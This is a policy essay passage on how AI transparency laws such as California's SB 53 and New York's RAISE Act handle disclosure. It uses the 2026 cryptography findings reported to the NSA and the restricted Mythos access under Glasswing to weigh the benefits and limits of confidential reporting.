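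The public had first heard of the findings three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe a statement in which the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

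The warning gave organisations a reason to speed up work that many had already planned. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare and Microsoft, backed the American guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) and promised to help others make the change. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their own systems several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. A June executive order had given federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest.

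None of these organisations needed to know how the attack worked. The US standards agency, NIST, had already published post-quantum methods that rest on different mathematics, and the new weaknesses do not affect them. A company can switch to these methods without knowing what is wrong with its old one. To patch an unknown software flaw, it first has to find the flaw, which might be anywhere in millions of lines of code. Glasswing's partners therefore needed the model, whereas the cryptography warning could work with almost all the details missing.

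Buterin's proposals for defending against pandemics resemble the cryptography case. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of many airborne diseases, so a hospital could start improving its ventilation after hearing only that an unreleased model was good at designing pathogens. Developing a vaccine would require far more detail.

But secrecy did cause confusion. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the type of mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, readers could not tell whether it referred to the same research. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reports that the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within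 days or weeks.

This confusion could have done real damage, because anyone who believed that AI had broken the new standards would have had a reason to delay the move that the NSA was recommending. The British centre explained on 3 December that the findings were unrelated, and the two companies did so on 5 December. An attacker would have gained very little if the NSA had said at the start that the findings were unrelated.

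No AI law seems to have required the companies to report the weaknesses. Nobody had been hurt and no model had deceived its developer, so the discovery was not a critical safety incident under state law. California's definition of catastrophic risk also does not cover an attack that human experts direct. So the companies could have sent California a complete and honest internal-use summary without mentioning what they had found.

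### Testing disclosure against the four preconditions

Of the things on the list that others need to restore a balance of power, disclosure best supplies awareness of what exists, even when officials have to keep the details secret. Neither the NSA nor its British counterpart told the public which algorithms were weak, but both turned what they knew into advice that anyone could follow. California's emergency office could in principle do the same with an internal-use summary, but it has no clear power to share the summary and probably lacks the technical staff of an intelligence agency.

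The second requirement is a limited gap in capability, and disclosure does not narrow that gap. On 8 April a hospital had the same security tools as on 6 April, though it now knew better ones existed. The gap between the leading developers did close quickly. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that by mid-May outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI was presumably well on the way to building that model before the announcement, since five weeks is very little time to build one in response.

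This should somewhat reassure supporters of a balance. The second-strongest AI kept up with the strongest, and in the cryptography case two rivals reached similar results independently. But both cases concern the same two companies. Axios also describes major companies and governments clamouring for access to these models so that they could see what they would face once attackers had similar tools. Knowing about the gap led them to ask for access, but somebody still had to grant it.

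OpenAI similarly said that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such restrictions keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they also preserve a gap between the organisations a company trusts and everyone else. Disclosure lets outsiders see that gap, but the company still decides who gets access.

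How much a warning helps depends on when it comes. Suppose a software company needs four months to search its products for flaws and repair them, and criminals get the new model when the public does, in month 6. If the company hears about the model in month 0, it finishes two months before the release. Under present law it hears in month 6, so it is exposed for four months. The state offices could in theory pass on a warning in month 3, but the company would still be exposed for one month.

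Defenders of real systems may have little time left. In June, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Their statement named no AI company, so it is hard to tell how much any particular disclosure influenced it. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" in an open letter covered by Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

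The disclosure came too late to protect some secrets. The NSA pointed out that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read once they have the means. If a government copied a company's messages in 2026, the company cannot protect those copies by changing its encryption in 2027. An earlier warning would have let companies protect more messages, but outsiders cannot work out how much earlier it could have come because Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they found the weaknesses.

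People also need the means to respond. The letter of August 2026 singled out hospitals and water treatment plants, which run old equipment and often have few security specialists. A hospital's staff may read every warning and still depend on a scanner that its manufacturer no longer updates. The hospital needs money for a new scanner, and disclosure can at most help its managers argue for it.

Other people are protected without hearing any warning. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, told reporters that about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, and that anyone whose devices update automatically will get further improvements without doing anything. A few large companies run the software behind most of this traffic, so warning them early can protect millions of other people. That is a good argument for telling them first, but it also means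 that everyone else depends on them.

### Transparency as a first step

Supporters of laws like SB 53 do not expect reports alone to restore a balance of power. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues value the law mainly for the evidence it produces. They expect many governments to want confidence that developers have tested a model properly before it goes on sale, and to want reports when a model causes serious harm in their country. California is finding out how to collect such information. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

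The cryptography case is good evidence for this view. If the companies had not reported these findings, the NSA could not have acted on them by telling operators to hurry. Likewise, an auditor, a court or an emergency agency cannot do anything about a model without knowing that it exists.

Evidence has to reach the people who would take the next step. In California, nobody has to tell the Legislature what the internal-use summaries contain. New York's arrangement is somewhat better because its office must include any recommended changes to the law in a yearly report to legislative leaders. The first report is due in 2028. If the best models keep improving by 28 points a year, they will by then be far ahead of those that legislators had in mind when they wrote the law.

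### Transparency as insufficient

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called SB 53 a good first step for transparency but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It objected that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and no minimum standard for those commitments. In ARI's example, a company could say in effect that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI also wanted a federal agency that could update the rules and act in an emergency, two powers that SB 53 does not provide.

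ARI goes slightly too far when it says that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed model has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. If the company has promised in its framework to fix such a problem, that promise is binding. But the law lets the company weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state would have no direct way to stop a company from changing a promise it found inconvenient.

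When ARI made this argument, it cited the original, stricter text of New York's RAISE Act as a better approach. New York has since replaced that text, so ARI's complaint now applies to both states.

Defenders of transparency can answer that all the powers ARI wants depend on information, and that in December the NSA got large companies to change their plans mostly by giving advice. But Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same internet as everybody else, so they had every reason to want stronger encryption. A company that wants to preserve a lead in AI research has much less reason to cooperate. With such a company, ARI has the stronger case, because an official who knows about the lead but cannot order an inspection or a pause can do very little.

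### Who gains from confidential reports

Some critics worry that confidential arrangements strengthen governments and the leading developers relative to everyone else. Stan made this argument about the White House's unpublished review framework. Glasswing raises a similar concern. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. Those companies could repair their products before smaller competitors could repair theirs.

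The cryptography findings make the worry more serious. The NSA, which spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, learned of weaknesses in cryptography that many people still use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit them and said the threat would remain "the domain of national security". This is more comforting for someone worried about a bank account than for a foreign government or a dissident, who may be more concerned about intelligence agencies than about thieves.

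There are also good replies to this. If the companies had published their methods, criminals and hostile states could have started work on attacks before most organisations had changed their encryption. The NSA publicly urged people to move to encryption methods without these weaknesses, which an agency that wanted only to exploit them would not have done. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner in Glasswing, and repairs to open-source software protect everyone who installs them, including competitors of the large companies.

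The worry also applies more to some kinds of disclosure than to others. An official gains new power over people from the details of a working attack or early use of a model like Mythos, but not from a quarterly summary that calls the risk of internal use low. No AI disclosure law made the companies share attack details or give early access, and the state laws don't limit what a government may do with what companies volunteer. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how long the governments' advantage will last.
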